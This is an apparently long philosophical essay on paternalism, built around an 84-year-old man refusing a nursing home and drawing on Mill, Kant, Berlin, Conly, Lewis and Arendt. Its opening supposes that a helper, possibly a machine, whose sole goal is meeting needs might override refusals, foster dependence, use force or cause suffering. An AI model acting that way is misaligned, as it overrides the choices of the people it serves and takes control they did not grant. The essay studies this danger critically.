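# Paternalism and cruelty in the name of care: how a goal of satisfying people's needs can go wrong

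## What needs, consent and paternalism mean

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, without that person's consent, for the person's own good. The word comes from the Latin *pater*, father. Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) attributes the controversy over it to the use of coercive means for a benevolent end. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples that range from motorcycle helmet laws to a husband who hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. People usually act this way because they see a need in someone else. If an agent's only goal is to meet people's needs, that goal gives it no reason to accept a refusal. It might override people, make itself indispensable to them, force help on them, or hurt them for a later benefit. The agent can be a relative, a profession, a state or a machine.

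Most of the difficulty appears in an ordinary case. A man of 84 lives alone in the house he has owned for forty years. He has fallen twice since the winter and forgets some of his tablets. His daughter, who does his shopping and most of his cooking, is sure that he needs to move to a nursing home. He refuses. He understands that he may fall again and would rather take that risk.

In *Experiences of moving an older parent into a care home*, a British interview study from 2023, conflict over the move came up in six of 13 interviews. One son had wanted his father to leave the house for years, but nothing had happened because "you can't force him". A daughter in *Experiences of members of the care triad on transitioning from home* (2025) recalled that her father "absolutely refused" and that the family eventually gave up.

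### Needs and wants

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not the person wants it. The old man wants to keep his garden, whereas he needs food, warmth and some protection against lying all night on the kitchen floor. Serious harm can fall well short of death. *Basic needs in normative contexts*, a 2021 review, sets the threshold at significant impairment of a person's normal functioning, so clothing and learning can count as needs too.

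This definition follows the British philosopher David Wiggins, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* presents alongside rival accounts. Many statements of need are incomplete without a purpose. If Mary needs a hat, one can ask what for. An arsonist needs a match in the same instrumental sense, but nobody has a reason to give him one. Wiggins distinguished instrumental needs from categorical needs, such as a baby's need for a clean nappy, where the purpose of avoiding harm is part of what "need" means.

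Wiggins also tried to define "must have", and Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, restates the attempt in terms of the futures that could realistically follow from now. A person needs a thing if, for some later time, the person has it in every realistic future in which he or she is unharmed at that time, and there is at least one such future. This test makes it hard for the daughter to show that her father needs the nursing home, because he needs it only if he comes to harm in every realistic future in which he stays out of it. With a night carer, or an alarm round his neck, he might stay at home unharmed. On this account, he needs something more general, such as protection from the consequences of a fall, and the nursing home is one way of supplying it.

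Colton thinks the test is too strict. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt needs a campfire, warm clothes and a dune buggy, though they could escape harm without any particular one of these. Wiggins's test also has trouble with risk, since drivers need seatbelts even though many people who never wear one never crash. Colton therefore asks whether life would go worse, in a particular way, without the thing than with it, and adds a second version that uses probabilities. That version suits falls, which are likely but not certain. It also makes the daughter's claim easier to justify. Her father can need the nursing home even if he might never fall again, and even if a night carer would have served as well, provided that no night carer is actually going to come. His needs then depend partly on what other people are prepared to do for him.

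Needs seem to make a stronger claim on others than wants do. *Medical need and health need* refers to a "moral edge" that claims from desire lack. One explanation is that people can give up most of their aims, but not the aim of avoiding serious harm. *An Idea we Cannot do Without* (Wiggins, 2005) attributes the categorical force of a need to "the unforsakeability of a certain end". Mary can stay indoors and do without the hat, but she cannot decide that serious harm will no longer be bad for her.

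In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued that people who have to respond to a claim appear to judge its urgency by objective criteria, not by how strongly the claimant wants the thing. A man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to others' help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to their help in getting enough to eat. Scanlon found the reasons for judging this way inconclusive and possibly circular. But if people do judge this way, the old man's refusal does not seem to reduce the urgency of his need, because that urgency never depended on his wanting help.

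Sceptics reply that needs have no special standing. Brian Barry held that a need is only as important as the end it serves, so all the interesting questions are about ends. James Griffin described scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment, a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on needs. The equipment meets a need because it serves their health, while the library is only something they want, though for good reasons. Griffin argued that it would be odd if a benefactor had to give them the thing they value less. On this view, the scholars should do the weighing themselves. Defenders of need answer that the concept allows this. David Braybrooke, and also Len Doyal and Ian Gough, give people in need a part in deciding what they need and how to meet it.

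Doyal and Gough go further and count autonomy itself as one of only two basic needs, along with physical health. This report uses "autonomy" to mean a person's ability and right to run their own life by their own judgement, but Doyal and Gough mean something narrower, the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Even in their sense, a move to an institution that protects the old man's hip could damage something else he needs, if living there leaves him less able to make decisions.

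### Stated and inferred needs

An old man says he needs a second handrail on the stairs. This is a stated need, which is what a person says they need or want. If a helper concludes from his behaviour, from tests or from theory that he needs a nursing home, that is an inferred need.

Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, divided need more finely, into four kinds, for the British social services. Normative need is what an expert defines as need by some standard. Felt need is what people report when asked, and expressed need is felt need turned into a demand for a service. A person has a comparative need when people with the same characteristics already receive a service and that person does not. Felt and expressed needs are stated, while normative and comparative needs are inferred. Bradshaw worked through the possible combinations, including one that fits the old man, in which experts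 affirm the need and similar people receive the service, but the person neither feels the need nor asks for anything. His examples included health visitors' postnatal visits to mothers who do not want them.

Bradshaw did not completely trust either experts or people themselves to judge what those people need. Experts disagree with one another, and they may apply middle-class norms to working-class households. People may not know what services exist, and many are reluctant to admit that they have lost some independence, so their saying they are fine is weak evidence of whether they need help.

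McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, denies that anyone feels a need. People feel thirst or breathlessness and infer the need behind it, much as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, and the inference can be wrong. A man whose medicine makes him thirsty, for example, may not need a drink. If people could feel their needs, each person would be the best judge of his or her own, which would answer the charge that talk of needs is paternalistic. McLeod thinks this explains why people might want to believe the view but gives no reason to think it true. If McLeod is right, the father does not necessarily know his needs better than his daughter does. Both infer them from signs such as the bruises and the missed tablets, and either may reason badly.

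*Assessing the Needs of Elderly People in a Home Environment* (2025) measured how far such judgements differ by comparing older people's ratings of their needs with those of their carers and a nurse. It reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.72 between older people and carers and 0.69 between older people and the nurse. Older people and carers nearly always agreed about food (0.92) but often disagreed about physical health (0.31), which is closer to the issue in the case of the old man's stairs. The older people also reported fewer needs overall than the carers or the nurse did. The figures don't show who was right, because a carer may notice needs that the older person misses or may read too much into what they see.

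Researchers sometimes still have to choose between a person's own account of their needs and their carer's. *Identifying and Addressing Unmet Needs in Dementia* (2025) gave the same questionnaire to ten people with dementia and their carers, and kept the carers' answers on the grounds that people with dementia often report considerably fewer needs. This shows that the two accounts differ, but it would take a further argument to show that the carer's is the accurate one.

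### When helping becomes paternalism

Suppose the daughter is right about the need. Whether acting on it would be paternalistic is a separate question, and Dworkin answers it with three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does so without Y's consent;
- X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

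If the daughter has two ambulance men carry her father out of the house, she plainly interferes. She also interferes if she tells him that he is going for a fortnight's rest when she has arranged a permanent place, because Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, as interference. Paternalism therefore doesn't require coercion, although Suber refers to coercive means. Cases in which she merely stops doing something are harder. If she stops doing his shopping so that he cannot manage, it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty or only withdrawn a favour. Dworkin does not settle a similar case, in which a parent who doesn't trust one child with money leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage, although the child had no legal claim to the money.

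The father has said no, so he clearly hasn't consented. But the condition requires only that consent be absent, so it also covers people who don't know what is being done to them. It would be met if someone secretly sewed a tracking device into his coat. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper, widens the condition to include acts that go against a person's values or are indifferent to them.

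The requirement about motive is the hardest to apply in real families. The daughter wants her father safe, but she may also want to sleep through the night or sell the house. Dworkin himself wonders whether "only" is too strong. *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* (2021) describes family carers who gradually take over decisions as they see a relative's judgement fail, because they fear the relative will fall or get lost. It also notes that the carers' own needs and wishes can differ from the relative's. An act with mixed motives may fail Dworkin's test and still affect the father in the same way as a purely paternalistic one.

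Philosophers divide paternalism into soft and hard. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed, involuntary or made without capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, tests whether the person chose "in a substantially voluntary way". In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. Hard paternalism allows interference even with an informed, voluntary choice. If the old man has forgotten his falls, or imagines that nursing homes tie people to their beds, a soft paternalist has grounds to correct him. If he knows the facts and still prefers to stay in his home with its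 stairs, only a hard paternalist can justify moving him.

Coercion means getting someone to comply by force, by threat or by removing the alternatives, while persuasion means giving reasons and leaving the alternatives open. The relatives in *Until death do us part* (2021) described persuading a parent to move as balancing the parent's autonomy against safety, and the move went more smoothly when the parent had proposed it. Circumstances can also remove alternatives without coercion. One older person in *Transitional care decision‐making through the eyes of older people and informal caregivers* (2023) had been "absolutely unwilling" to enter a nursing home but chose to go because failing health and the limits of what family could do left no other option. It would have been coercion if a relative had withdrawn help to bring about the move.

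### Four failures

A helper whose whole aim is to meet needs can fail people in four ways:

- overriding a refusal;
- seeking status or dependence, so that the person looks up to the helper or cannot manage without the helper;
- using force;
- inflicting suffering for a later benefit.

The last of these can amount to cruelty, which means knowingly inflicting serious suffering on someone in one's power, or being indifferent to it. Under this definition, a person with a kind motive can still be cruel.

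These failures often occur together, but a carer can override a refusal without committing the others. If the daughter tells the lie about a fortnight's rest, and her father packs his own bag, likes the food and makes a friend, she has overridden his refusal without using force or making him suffer. She also hasn't made herself indispensable, since the staff now do what she used to do. She would be using force if she had someone carry him to the car. She would be making him suffer for a later benefit if she kept the family from visiting for two months, knowing that he would be wretched, because she believed loneliness would help him settle. She could also have sought his dependence without overriding any refusal, by taking over his cooking and bank account years ago, with his thanks, because she liked to be needed.

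Dependence can also grow without anyone seeking it. Residents interviewed for *Residents’ experiences of paternalism in nursing homes* (2023) took it for granted that staff made the decisions, and some were wary of asking for help even though staff urged them to ask. One resident, however, could say no to the physiotherapists, who respected the refusal.

Surveys of dementia care at home suggest that overriding people's wishes is more common than using the plainest kinds of force. *Involuntary Treatment in Dementia Care at Home* (Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues, 2020) analysed data on 844 people in the Netherlands and Belgium and found that 51% received care that they resisted or that went against their wishes. Of these, 83% received "non-consensual care", 41% psychotropic drugs and 18% physical restraint. Non-consensual care can also involve force. *Implementation and effectiveness of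 an intervention to Prevent and Reduce Involuntary Treatment* (2025) defines it as care that limits how a person organises their own life, and includes forced feeding and enforced washing. Many people in the 2020 study may also have lacked capacity, so the figures are weak evidence of how often carers overrule someone like the old man, who understands the risk.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions about paternalism. Philosophical argument can test whether a need gives anyone the authority to impose a remedy, but it cannot establish how often people act as if it did. Historical inquiry can document how well-meaning people came to permit cruelty, though historians tend to study the cases that went badly. A formal model shows what an agent with a given goal would do if the model's assumptions hold. Experiments on helpers can isolate a motive, such as the wish for status,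 but they usually involve strangers and low stakes. Trials and natural experiments of compulsory care come closest to measuring whether compulsion benefits the people who undergo it, though only in the services studied. Tests of AI assistants show how particular systems respond when they have to guess what a user needs, and the results soon go out of date. Statutes and court rulings set out what helpers may do, but records of practice are needed to find out whether helpers comply.

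## Does knowing what someone needs give authority over them?

Suppose the daughter is right, and her father will break his hip if he stays in his house. She might reason as follows:

1. He needs to move.
2. I know that he needs to move.
3. Anyone who knows what a person needs may make sure that he gets it, even if he refuses.
4. So I may move him.

The third step turns knowledge into authority, though families mostly quarrel about the first two. Few people would accept the third step elsewhere. An accountant may know exactly which debts a client needs to pay, but has no right to pay them from the client's account without asking.

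### Mill's two arguments

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), denied that knowing what an adult needs gives others authority over their conduct when it harms nobody else. He gave two arguments, which are easy to confuse.

Mill's argument from knowledge is that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular case. So when society interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so badly. His argument from choosing is that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if someone else could have planned one that was better in itself. This argument applies even when the outsider knows more.

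Both arguments appear in a passage about custom in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*. Mill thought custom deserved some deference as evidence of what other people had learned from experience, but he gave three reasons for not simply obeying it. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but the lesson may not suit a particular person's circumstances or character. Third, even if a custom is good and does suit him, following it merely because it is the custom does nothing to develop his perception or judgement.

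Mill's objections to following custom also apply to following a helper. If the daughter knows only that falls are common at 84, her experience is too narrow. If she knows all about falls but not what the garden means to her father, her advice may be sound and still not suit him. She can fix both faults by learning more. If she could predict better than her father how he would feel after a year in each place, the objection that she knows too little would no longer apply. Mill's point about judgement would still stand, because her father would not have made the choice himself, however good it was.

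A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the chance that the person chooses well and *q* the chance that the helper does. Let *B* be the benefit of a good choice over a bad one, and *c* what the person loses simply because somebody else decides. Overriding the person does more good than harm, on average, only if

(*q* − *p*) × *B* > *c*

According to the argument from knowledge, *q* is usually smaller than *p*, so the left side is negative. As the helper's knowledge improves, *q* rises and that argument weakens, but *c* stays the same. If *c* is weighed like any other drawback, however, a large enough benefit will outweigh it once the helper is the better judge. Ruling that out requires a side constraint, a limit that helpers may not trade against expected benefit.

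Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, thought that Mill had confused two views. One is that coercion is bad in itself because it frustrates people's desires. The other is that only freedom produces critical, original and independent characters. The second view is an empirical claim, and Berlin thought the historical evidence was against it. James Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, had pointed out that love of truth and fiery individualism grew at least as often among strict Calvinists, or under military discipline, as in tolerant societies.

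If Stephen was right, Mill cannot rely on the claim that choosing trains people's judgement. That claim was never much help in the old man's case, since at 84 he isn't developing his judgement for later. Mill needs the simpler idea that if someone else runs your life, even well, it is less your own. Many people find this idea compelling. Others would happily let somebody else decide, and it is hard to see what argument would show that they are mistaken.

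Mill also limited who could use either argument. He excluded children, and he accepted despotism over peoples he called backward, provided the ruler aimed to improve them. So even a defender of liberty approved of paternal rule over whole populations he judged incapable of running their own affairs.

### Kant and Berlin on benevolent rulers

Kant reached a similar conclusion to Mill's without claiming that people are good judges of their own interests. Kant, in *Theory and Practice*, an essay of 1793, argued in roughly these steps:

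- People disagree about what happiness consists of, and their ideas of it change.
- A law that binds everyone therefore cannot rest on anyone's conception of happiness.
- The law may restrict a person's freedom only to make it compatible with everyone else's.
- A ruler who treats subjects as a father treats small children makes them rely on his judgement of how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all.
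- Such a government leaves its subjects with no rights, however benevolent it is.

Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism".

The premise about disagreement holds better for happiness than for needs. People with very different ideas of a good life agree that everyone has to eat, so a state can know that its citizens need food without favouring anyone's idea of happiness. But people disagree when a need competes with something else. The old man accepts that a broken hip would be bad for him, but he gives more weight to staying at home than his daughter does.

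The premise about dependence holds even if the ruler and the subjects have exactly the same idea of happiness and the ruler supplies it. They would still have it only as a favour that he could withdraw, and more knowledge would not change this. Kant applied the point unevenly, though. He gave the vote only to men who were their own masters, which excluded women, domestic servants and labourers, the people most likely to depend on someone else's kindness.

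Kant's objection is also narrower than later writers sometimes make it. Berlin attributes to Kant the claim that paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable, but Kant was describing a constitution that suspends its subjects' entire freedom, which a seat-belt law doesn't do. Kant would still have objected to the grounds for the law if its only purpose was to make drivers better off, because, as the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains, he did not consider citizens' happiness a proper end of the state.

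Berlin's own target was an argument that passes coercion off as freedom. It starts with the harmless wish to be one's own master. A person who wants that may come to think of himself as divided between a rational self that ought to rule and impulses that ought to obey. Someone else then claims to know what the rational self wants. If that is the person's "real" self, the argument goes, it has already agreed to whatever is good for him, so forcing him to do it isn't coercion, and he is free even while he struggles.

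Berlin allowed that forcing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, and may even give them more liberty. He did not claim that it is always wrong. He used the phrase "monstrous impersonation" for equating what a person would choose if he were wiser with what he actually chooses. The daughter does this if she says that deep down he wants to go. She is then denying that he really refuses, so nothing he says could count against her. If she instead says, "You don't want this, and I am doing it anyway because you'll be safer," she admits that she is overriding him and owes him a justification.

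### When a state decides what people need

In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville imagined a despotism without cruelty. As people become more equal, he argued, each withdraws into a small circle of family and friends. Above them would stand "an immense and tutelary power" that provides for their security, supplies their necessities, manages their main concerns and is the sole judge of their happiness. It would resemble a parent, except that it would keep people children forever instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would rarely force anyone to act, but would regulate daily life with small, uniform rules until people lost the habit of deciding for themselves.

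Tocqueville thought that elections would soften this arrangement without curing it, because citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master. He also thought that people who no longer managed their own small affairs would choose their rulers badly, so the one freedom left to them would decay too. He offered no measurements to support this prediction. Mill was mostly concerned with how interference harms one person on one occasion. Tocqueville adds a harm that builds up over many small acts of help, each of which may be worth having.

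Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus, three Hungarian philosophers from the circle around the Marxist philosopher George Lukács, had lived under a state that claimed to provide for everyone. Their *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983) is an account of Soviet-type societies. In *Needs Under Dictatorship*, a 1984 review, Walford quotes their description of a Soviet plan as "an integrated system of binding orders". It was not a forecast of what people would want. Mill's argument from knowledge applies here to a whole economy. Without a free market to show them what people wanted, the planners devoted resources to goods that nobody wanted.

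The authors also described a relationship much like the one Kant had feared, in which the state provided flats, heating, clothes and theatre tickets as amenities it could take back, and citizens had a duty to feel grateful and show it. According to a passage quoted in Partisan Review (1985), the Soviet bureaucracy had to be inefficient because its real function was to put off satisfying the population's needs. If so, the planners were delaying help rather than giving it too eagerly, having found that whoever decides which needs count can also make most of them wait.

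Critics have questioned parts of this account. Walford thought it absurd that a small party leadership could have overpowered hundreds of millions of people, most of whom seem to have accepted the system and attended to their own affairs. In the 1999 paper *Has the dictatorship over needs ended in eastern Europe?*, Andor complained that the concept had nothing to do with living standards. In Hungary these rose until the early 1980s, whereas the market reforms after 1989 brought mass unemployment and homelessness. Andor's evidence helps show which system met more needs, but it doesn't answer the complaint about authority, because people can be better fed without having any say in what they are given.

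People in serious need may even ask to be ruled. Fehér (1982), in *Paternalism as a mode of legitimation in Soviet-type societies*, pointed to the sans-culottes, the Parisian radicals of 1793–4, who needed bread and demanded a terroristic and paternalist state to secure it. That state later killed many people, including sans-culottes.

Michael Ignatieff's *The Needs of Strangers* (1984) extended the worry to the welfare state. Ignatieff thought it was dangerous to presume to know another person's needs better than that person does, and that doctors, social workers and parents could all abuse this presumption. He still wanted to talk about needs, since some people cannot speak for themselves and others must speak for them. But he was concerned that an administration can deliver the pension and the home help on time and still humiliate the person who receives them.

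One response is to let people argue publicly about what they need. Maria Márkus, a sociologist from the same Hungarian circle, took this view in the 1990s. According to Grumley (2023), in *György Márkus 75% Mensch*, she rejected every attempt by experts or officials to define other people's needs, and treated interpreting needs as a democratic task. This would help with a pension scheme, but it would do less for the old man, who could lose the vote on whether people like him need nursing homes.

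### Whether paternalism is an insult

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of what it implies about the person interfered with. *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019) describes two influential versions of this view. Seana Shiffrin counts A's behaviour as paternalist if A aims to affect B or something under B's control, substitutes her judgement or agency for B's in a matter that is B's to decide, and does so because she regards hers as in some way superior. Shiffrin does not require A to be trying to benefit B, but Jonathan Quong does. He also requires A to act on a negative judgement about B's ability to look after his own interests even when B has the relevant information.

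In an example from Fox's paper, Angus has decided to give up smoking. His brother Malcolm knows that Angus usually fails in the first week, so every morning he buys up all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may well help him do what he wants. The case still looks paternalistic, because Malcolm has treated his brother as a child to be managed when he could have talked to him. Shiffrin and Quong would say that he has insulted Angus by denying his standing as someone who runs his own life. This would be an insult even if Malcolm were right about Angus's willpower, so better knowledge would not remove it.

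Fox agrees that paternalism insults people but denies that the insult is special to it. People owe one another "recognition respect" as moral equals, whatever their talents, and a burglar who takes someone's television also fails to show it. Paternalism may concern more important matters than a television, but that could make the insult more severe without making it a different kind of insult. Fox also denies that the insult lies in the low opinion itself, drawing on David Enoch's argument that nobody has a moral right to be thought competent. Malcolm may believe what the evidence supports about his brother Angus, and if he wrongs him, he does so by acting on that belief.

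Fox then argues that a caring motive makes the wrong less serious. Someone who interferes for Angus's own sake at least acknowledges that Angus matters. The motive is also some evidence of good character, and people who have a duty to help others must act before they can be certain, so they will sometimes misjudge. A burglar who gives the proceeds to the poor also has a partial excuse, but his victim has no reason to feel less insulted, because he didn't do it for her.

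This fits how most people react to families. The daughter who packs her father's bag without asking deserves more patience than a neighbour who does it because he wants the house. But an excuse reduces blame without giving permission. Fox still sets a high bar for paternalism because it intrudes on decisions that belong to someone else, and warns that it can destroy the relationship the care came from.

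The excuse is also open only to someone who acted for the person's sake, which matters for an agent whose only goal is to meet needs. Fox imagines an impartial utilitarian who goes around interfering with people to maximise total happiness, and who might make Angus happier without caring about him. A helper who only wanted as many needs met as possible would be in much the same position. It would help the father because doing so added to the number of needs met, so on Fox's account it could not plead that it had acted for his sake.

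### Conly's case for coercion

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, attacks the assumption that leaving people alone is the respectful thing to do. If a man is about to drink antifreeze in the belief that it is a sports drink, anyone decent will stop him, and will grab his arm if he doesn't believe the warning. To let him drink because it was his decision would be, in her words, "a piece of gratuitous cruelty". Conly thinks that many ordinary choices are like this one:

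1. People should be free to choose for themselves mainly because they are good at choosing what serves their own goals.
2. In many situations they are not. They make predictable errors, and information and care often fail to correct them.
3. Some of these errors cost people things that they themselves value highly, such as health and a long life.
4. Where a law can prevent such an error at a lower cost than the error itself, people are better off by their own standards if the law forces them.

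Soft paternalists could accept the antifreeze case, because the man doesn't know what is in the glass. Conly replies that there is no clean line between knowing and not knowing. Motorcyclists who refuse helmets can often state the risk, but they don't vividly imagine life after a head injury. They "sort of know", as most people do about most things. For the same reason, she expects little from giving people information. When New York City made fast-food restaurants display calories, a study she cites found that 57% of customers noticed the figures and 9% said they were influenced by them, but their receipts showed no change in what they bought.

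Conly sets four tests for a coercive law. It must prevent something that works against people's own long-term ends, it must be effective, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological ones, and it must be the most efficient means available. These tests rule out many laws. Conly cannot understand why anyone collects licence plates, but she would leave collectors alone because collecting is their goal. She hesitates to ban sugary drinks because people enjoy them so much, and she thinks the benefits of alcohol outweigh its dangers.

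Conly argues that if *p* is low, Mill's own argument from knowledge favours interference. She meets the argument from choosing more directly, by denying that autonomy is worth what people lose through it. She answers the fear of despotism by saying that everybody has these weaknesses, so they give no group a claim to rule the rest. An elected government can pass laws that protect all citizens, including legislators, from themselves. This would not have reassured Tocqueville, who expected the tutelary power to be elected. Conly thinks that people exaggerate such dangers and that voters can repeal a bad law. Whether they would depends partly on whether protection makes people worse at governing themselves, and neither writer has evidence that settles that question.

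Conly's argument helps the daughter less than it may seem to, because Conly wants laws, not individuals interfering in one another's lives. The old man also may not be making an error, since he knows the risk and prefers his house. His daughter could reply that people cling to whatever arrangement they already have, which is one of the biases on Conly's list. But after he has lived there for forty years, it would be hard for anyone to tell that bias from love of the house.

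### Testing both sides on a cigarette ban

Conly's best example is a ban on cigarettes. Smoking greatly raises the risk of illness and early death, which would defeat nearly everything else smokers want. The philosopher Robert Goodin, on whom she relies, says people choose to smoke because they think wishfully, assume that a habit that hasn't hurt them yet never will, and give too little weight to future pain. The pleasure is mostly relief from a craving that smoking created. Governments had already tried education, restrictions in public places and high taxes. About 20% of American adults still smoked, even though a packet a day cost $3,285 a year at $9 a packet. Conly concludes that a ban is worth trying and that legislators could reverse it if it failed.

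The figure of 20% is out of date. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the smoking rate at 11.5% in 2021, without a national ban. Conly had written that even 10% was not on the horizon, and that 10% would still be too high. The fall weakens her claim that milder methods had done what they could, though it doesn't refute her, because millions of people still smoke. Her confidence that a ban would work also rests on a guess. She argues that Prohibition failed because most drinkers saw no harm in drinking, whereas everyone accepts that smoking is dangerous, and she concedes there would be a black market at first.

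Mill's argument from knowledge only partly applies to a smoking ban. Public health officials know the average risk better than most smokers do, but they don't know how much any particular smoker enjoys smoking. A reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation, an American libertarian organisation, reports having smoked for 35 years, enjoyed every cigarette including the first, and stopped only because of illness. The reviewer accuses Conly of ignoring costs and imagining benefits. One contented smoker's report doesn't show that a ban would do more harm than good overall. But a ban would bind contented smokers as well as those who long to stop, and only those who long to stop can be said to gain by their own standards.

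Berlin's distinction separates the same two groups. Conly says that smokers typically wish they had never started. Relying on that wish means taking smokers at their word, without inventing a hidden self. Telling the reviewer that he or she really wanted to stop all along would be the impersonation Berlin described. A ban limited to people who have not yet started would spare current smokers the craving, which is the largest drawback Conly admits. However, these future smokers have expressed no regrets, so legislators would have to infer what they will want from what other people have said.

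The argument from choosing seems weaker here than in the case of the old man. A person can still live almost any kind of life without cigarettes, whereas moving to a nursing home changes every hour of the day. Addiction also takes away some of the control that Mill wanted to protect. But Mill thought that a tax designed to make alcohol harder to get, the kind of milder measure many people prefer, differed from prohibition only in degree. Conly makes the same observation about cigarettes, but she takes it as a reason to accept the ban, while Mill took it as a reason to reject the tax.

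Defenders of respect object to the means. *Against Paternalism*, a libertarian critique of Conly, points out that someone who throws away a protesting smoker's cigarettes does not respect the smoker, even if the smoker wants to quit. It also predicts that a ban on making cigarettes would almost inevitably lead to punishing smokers, which Conly opposes. This is a serious worry, since a law that ends up fining or jailing the people it was meant to protect would fail her test of costs. But a ban, unlike Malcolm's trips to the shops, applies to everyone and so doesn't single out Angus as weak.

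Even supporters of a cigarette ban disagree about why it would be right. Conly (2016), in *The case for banning cigarettes*, agrees with Grill and Voigt that a ban is morally permissible but finds their justification for it unclear.

None of these writers accepts the daughter's third step as it stands. Even Conly would not ban smoking just because people need to stop. She also requires that the law serve their own ends, work, cost less than it saves and do better than the alternatives. Kant would reject a ban justified only by the smokers' welfare, and Mill would reject it for informed adults, even if it passed all four tests. Argument can establish what a helper would have to show and which objections would remain.

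The values of *p* and *q* have to come from evidence. Mill's claim that interference usually goes wrong and Conly's claim that paternalist laws will on the whole help far more than they hurt are both claims about frequency. Conly has plenty of evidence about *p*, because she shows that people often choose badly for themselves. But the case for overriding them also depends on *q*, and legislators, doctors and daughters have the same kind of brain as everyone else, so they can be wrong too. To find out how often they are wrong, researchers have to observe people who are given the power to restrict someone else's choices.

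## How care can come to permit cruelty

Officials in Australia and Canada held power of this kind over Indigenous families for most of a century. They took children from their parents, often saying it was for the children's good. Many of the children went hungry or suffered beatings and sexual abuse, and some never saw their parents again. Two national inquiries later collected the evidence. C. S. Lewis and Hannah Arendt had each tried to explain, in other contexts, how people who want to help can do great harm with a clear conscience. If they were right, the reasoning they described should appear in what the officials wrote.

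### Lewis on treatment without end

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, Lewis attacked the view that it is barbarous to punish people because they deserve it, and that the state should punish only to deter others or to reform the offender. He thought nearly everyone in England had come to hold this view. Many who hold it also think of crime as a kind of illness, so they see reform as treatment. Lewis pointed out that the treatment would be just as compulsory as the punishment it replaced. The offender would still lose his home, his friends and his liberty, but nobody would ask whether he deserved to.

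Lewis thought that offenders would lose two protections along with that question, the first being a fixed end to the sentence. A thief who deserves two years goes free after two years, even if he still wants to steal, but a thief under treatment is held until he is cured, and only the people treating him can say when that is. Lewis wrote the essay after reading a letter in a left-wing weekly that argued the law should treat a certain crime as a disease. The letter writer objected to prisons releasing such offenders, not to prisons locking them up.

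The other protection is that anybody may object. Nobody needs training to judge that a sentence is unjust, and when eighteenth-century English juries thought the penalties too harsh, they refused to convict, which eventually led to reform. But whether a treatment works is a technical question. Lewis imagines a member of the public protesting that a punishment is hideously unjust, and the experts replying with statistics showing that it deters or cures. The offender has even less standing to object than the public, because the theory puts him in a class with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals".

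Lewis concluded that good people who acted consistently on this theory would be as cruel as the greatest tyrants. A robber baron may tire of cruelty or decide that he is rich enough, but people who torment others for their own good carry on "with the approval of their own conscience". Lewis also feared what bad rulers would do with the theory. One school of psychology already regarded religion as a neurosis, so a government that found Christians inconvenient could send them for treatment and call any resulting deaths regrettable accidents.

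Lewis showed that if cure is the only standard, nothing in the theory limits how long or how harshly experts may treat someone. But a legislature that believes in treatment can still cap its length, and a court can still review it. Lewis also admitted that in most countries custom and class interest had distorted the old penal codes, so desert had never been very reliable protection. Desert also doesn't protect people who aren't accused of anything. A government that confines a child for her own protection doesn't claim that she has done wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether she has served long enough.

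### Arendt on pity for a mass

Lewis blamed a theory, but Arendt blamed a feeling. In *On Revolution*, she asked why the French Revolution turned to terror after bringing the poor into politics. Part of her answer depends on distinguishing compassion, pity and solidarity, which people often confuse. Compassion means suffering with someone, and a person can feel it for only one sufferer at a time. Pity means being sorry without sharing the suffering, so it can extend to a whole class or nation. Solidarity is a rather dispassionate principle of making common cause with the oppressed for the sake of something like human dignity, which the rich and the strong also have.

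Arendt thought that pity led to violence in roughly this way:

- The revolutionaries faced so many miserable people that they stopped seeing anyone in particular and saw a single suffering mass.
- Their pity had no limit, because the misery seemed to have none.
- Beside so much misery, it looked like mockery to apply the same laws to people in palaces and people sleeping under bridges.
- Persuasion and compromise were too slow for people who needed bread, so only violence seemed quick enough.
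- Particular people, including old friends, counted for little against the suffering of the multitude.

She quotes a petition in which one of the sections of Paris asked the members of the National Convention to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity. The petitioners compared this to a surgeon cutting off a gangrenous limb to save the body. Lewis's offender is at least supposed to benefit from his own treatment, but the people this petition treats as the limb would die for the benefit of the French people.

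Arendt argues that pity has "a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself". Her evidence is thin. Besides a petition that she says she took almost at random, she relies heavily on two works of fiction, Melville's *Billy Budd* and Dostoevsky's "The Grand Inquisitor". She also suspects that Robespierre's pity may have been a pretext for wanting power, in which case pity would explain much less.

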